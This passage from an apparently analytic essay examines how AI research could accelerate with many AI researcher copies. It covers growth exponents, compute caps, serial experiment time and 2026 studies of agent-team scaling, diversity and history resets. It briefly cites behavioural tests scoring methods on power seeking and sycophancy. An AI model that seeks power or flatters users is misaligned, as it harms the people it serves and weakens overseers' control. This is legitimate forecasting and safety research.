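The earlier growth example gives rough numbers for these cases. As before, φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8. If experimental compute is not a constraint and usable research effort grows as A^p, where A is the quality of the algorithms, then the long-run exponent is φ + λp, up to p = 1.

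| Growth of usable effort (p) | Long-run exponent | Time for each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.3 | 19% shorter than the last |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 9% shorter |
| 0.625 | 1.0 | the same |

Trammell doesn't estimate how fast the cap rises and says researchers have barely studied this question. But he expects a large one-time jump when AI takes over research, because copies start with identical knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training.

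Once a lab hit the cap, extra AI researchers would add nothing, and neither would extra chips, because the cap applies to research inputs as a whole. A lab that added only researchers could mistake this for a σ of zero.

Part of the cap comes from the serial depth of experiments, meaning the steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose each round of research takes a week of planning and a week of training. AI researchers who planned instantly would double the number of rounds per year, but adding more researchers or running more chips in parallel would not shorten the week of training. Faster chips would speed up each round further, as would shorter experiments if researchers could learn as much from them. Ord treats the time each feedback loop takes as central to how an intelligence explosion unfolds, and calls it a neglected parameter.

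Experiments with growing numbers of agents show diminishing returns, but they are weak evidence of a hard cap on what adding agents can achieve. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to recreate the program pandoc. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 reached 55%. Each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Recreating a known program also needs fewer new ideas than research does.

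*AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of research agents with a formula in which extra agents have diminishing returns, but enough of them reach a perfect score however little time they have. This last assumption, which Trammell rejects, is built into the formula, and a good fit at ordinary team sizes doesn't test it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran something closer to a direct test. They gave copies of a small model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up a kernel or writing a formal proof, and kept the best solution. When the copies worked independently, 50 of them achieved 81–100% of the gain that 100 did. Doubling the number of copies could add this little even if they didn't duplicate each other's work. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 independent attempts is on average already 90% as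 far above the mean as the best of 100.

Results from large teams that shared their work are better evidence of a limit. Wang and colleagues compared one team of 100 agents with one team of 64 on four tasks, and the larger team did worse on all four. Each extra agent had its own sandbox (an isolated workspace for running code), so the larger team had more capacity to test ideas as well as more labor. This makes it hard to attribute the drop to a low σ.

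### Making the copies less alike

Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones. Developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain, so they could fine-tune copies in different ways or let each one keep learning from its own work. This is plausible, but models from different companies are similar, which suggests that separate training isn't enough and that developers would have to aim for variety.

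Some evidence already supports several remedies that use fewer resources. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of models' answers. Chen and colleagues had a model reject any proposed method that wasn't novel enough. In two trials, this raised the winning method's novelty from about 40 to about 65 on a 100-point scale, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. In separate behavioral tests, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

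Shared logs keep agents from redoing work if the agents read them. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents posted results, the agents achieved 17% of the possible safety improvement, down from 23%, though each condition was run only once. Wen and colleagues found that sharing worked best when every agent had a local copy of all the findings. Agents that had to search a remote database mostly searched by keyword and missed useful results they hadn't known to look for.

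Sharing results can also make agents more alike, because they all read about the same early success. One way to counter this is to give them specialized roles as well. In all seven comparisons in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that did both produced kernels that ran in 1.3–33.9% less time than those from agents that only shared, and they also beat agents that explored independently.

Another answer is to split the agents into small, separate teams. Wang and colleagues found that when they split 100 agents into ten teams of ten, the best team beat a single team of 100 by 8–30%. It also beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Agents could build on their teammates' discoveries, and a mistaken early consensus in one team couldn't spread to the others. Adding a manager to assign the work made teams perform worse.

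An agent can also get stuck repeating itself. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents thought less about each proposal and made smaller changes as their sessions grew longer. When the task was to train a small language model, four parallel agents did no better than one agent with the same total budget. A team of agents that shared candidate solutions did better when it periodically erased its history and restarted from its best solution so far.

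A separate test on a programming contest isolated the effect of erasing the agents' history. A team that had plateaued gained 1.4% when it continued and 9.2% when it restarted without its history, at about 60% of the cost. The gains varied widely over three runs, but single agents and independent agents also benefited from restarting. Agents that stall may therefore still be able to find new ideas, and this may include METR's agents that plateaued on the NanoGPT speedrun.

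These remedies matter more as teams grow. In the illustration, doubling the pool from 200 ideas to 400 gives 100 researchers only 12% more distinct ideas, but gives 1,000 researchers 85% more. Trials with five or nine agents may therefore be a poor guide to how much variety would help a lab with thousands, although each agent in those trials made many proposals.

Trammell suggests giving ever-larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as NanoGPT training, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. That would show when extra agents start to duplicate work and to what extent better coordination delays the duplication. If the organizers also varied experimental compute, as in the speedrun trial outlined earlier, they could count the distinct ideas at each combination of group size and compute. If agents proposed a larger number of distinct ideas when they had more compute, new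 results would be giving them new ideas, and the agents' similarity would be making it harder to replace compute with labor. If they didn't, the lab would benefit more from researchers with different ideas than from more chips.
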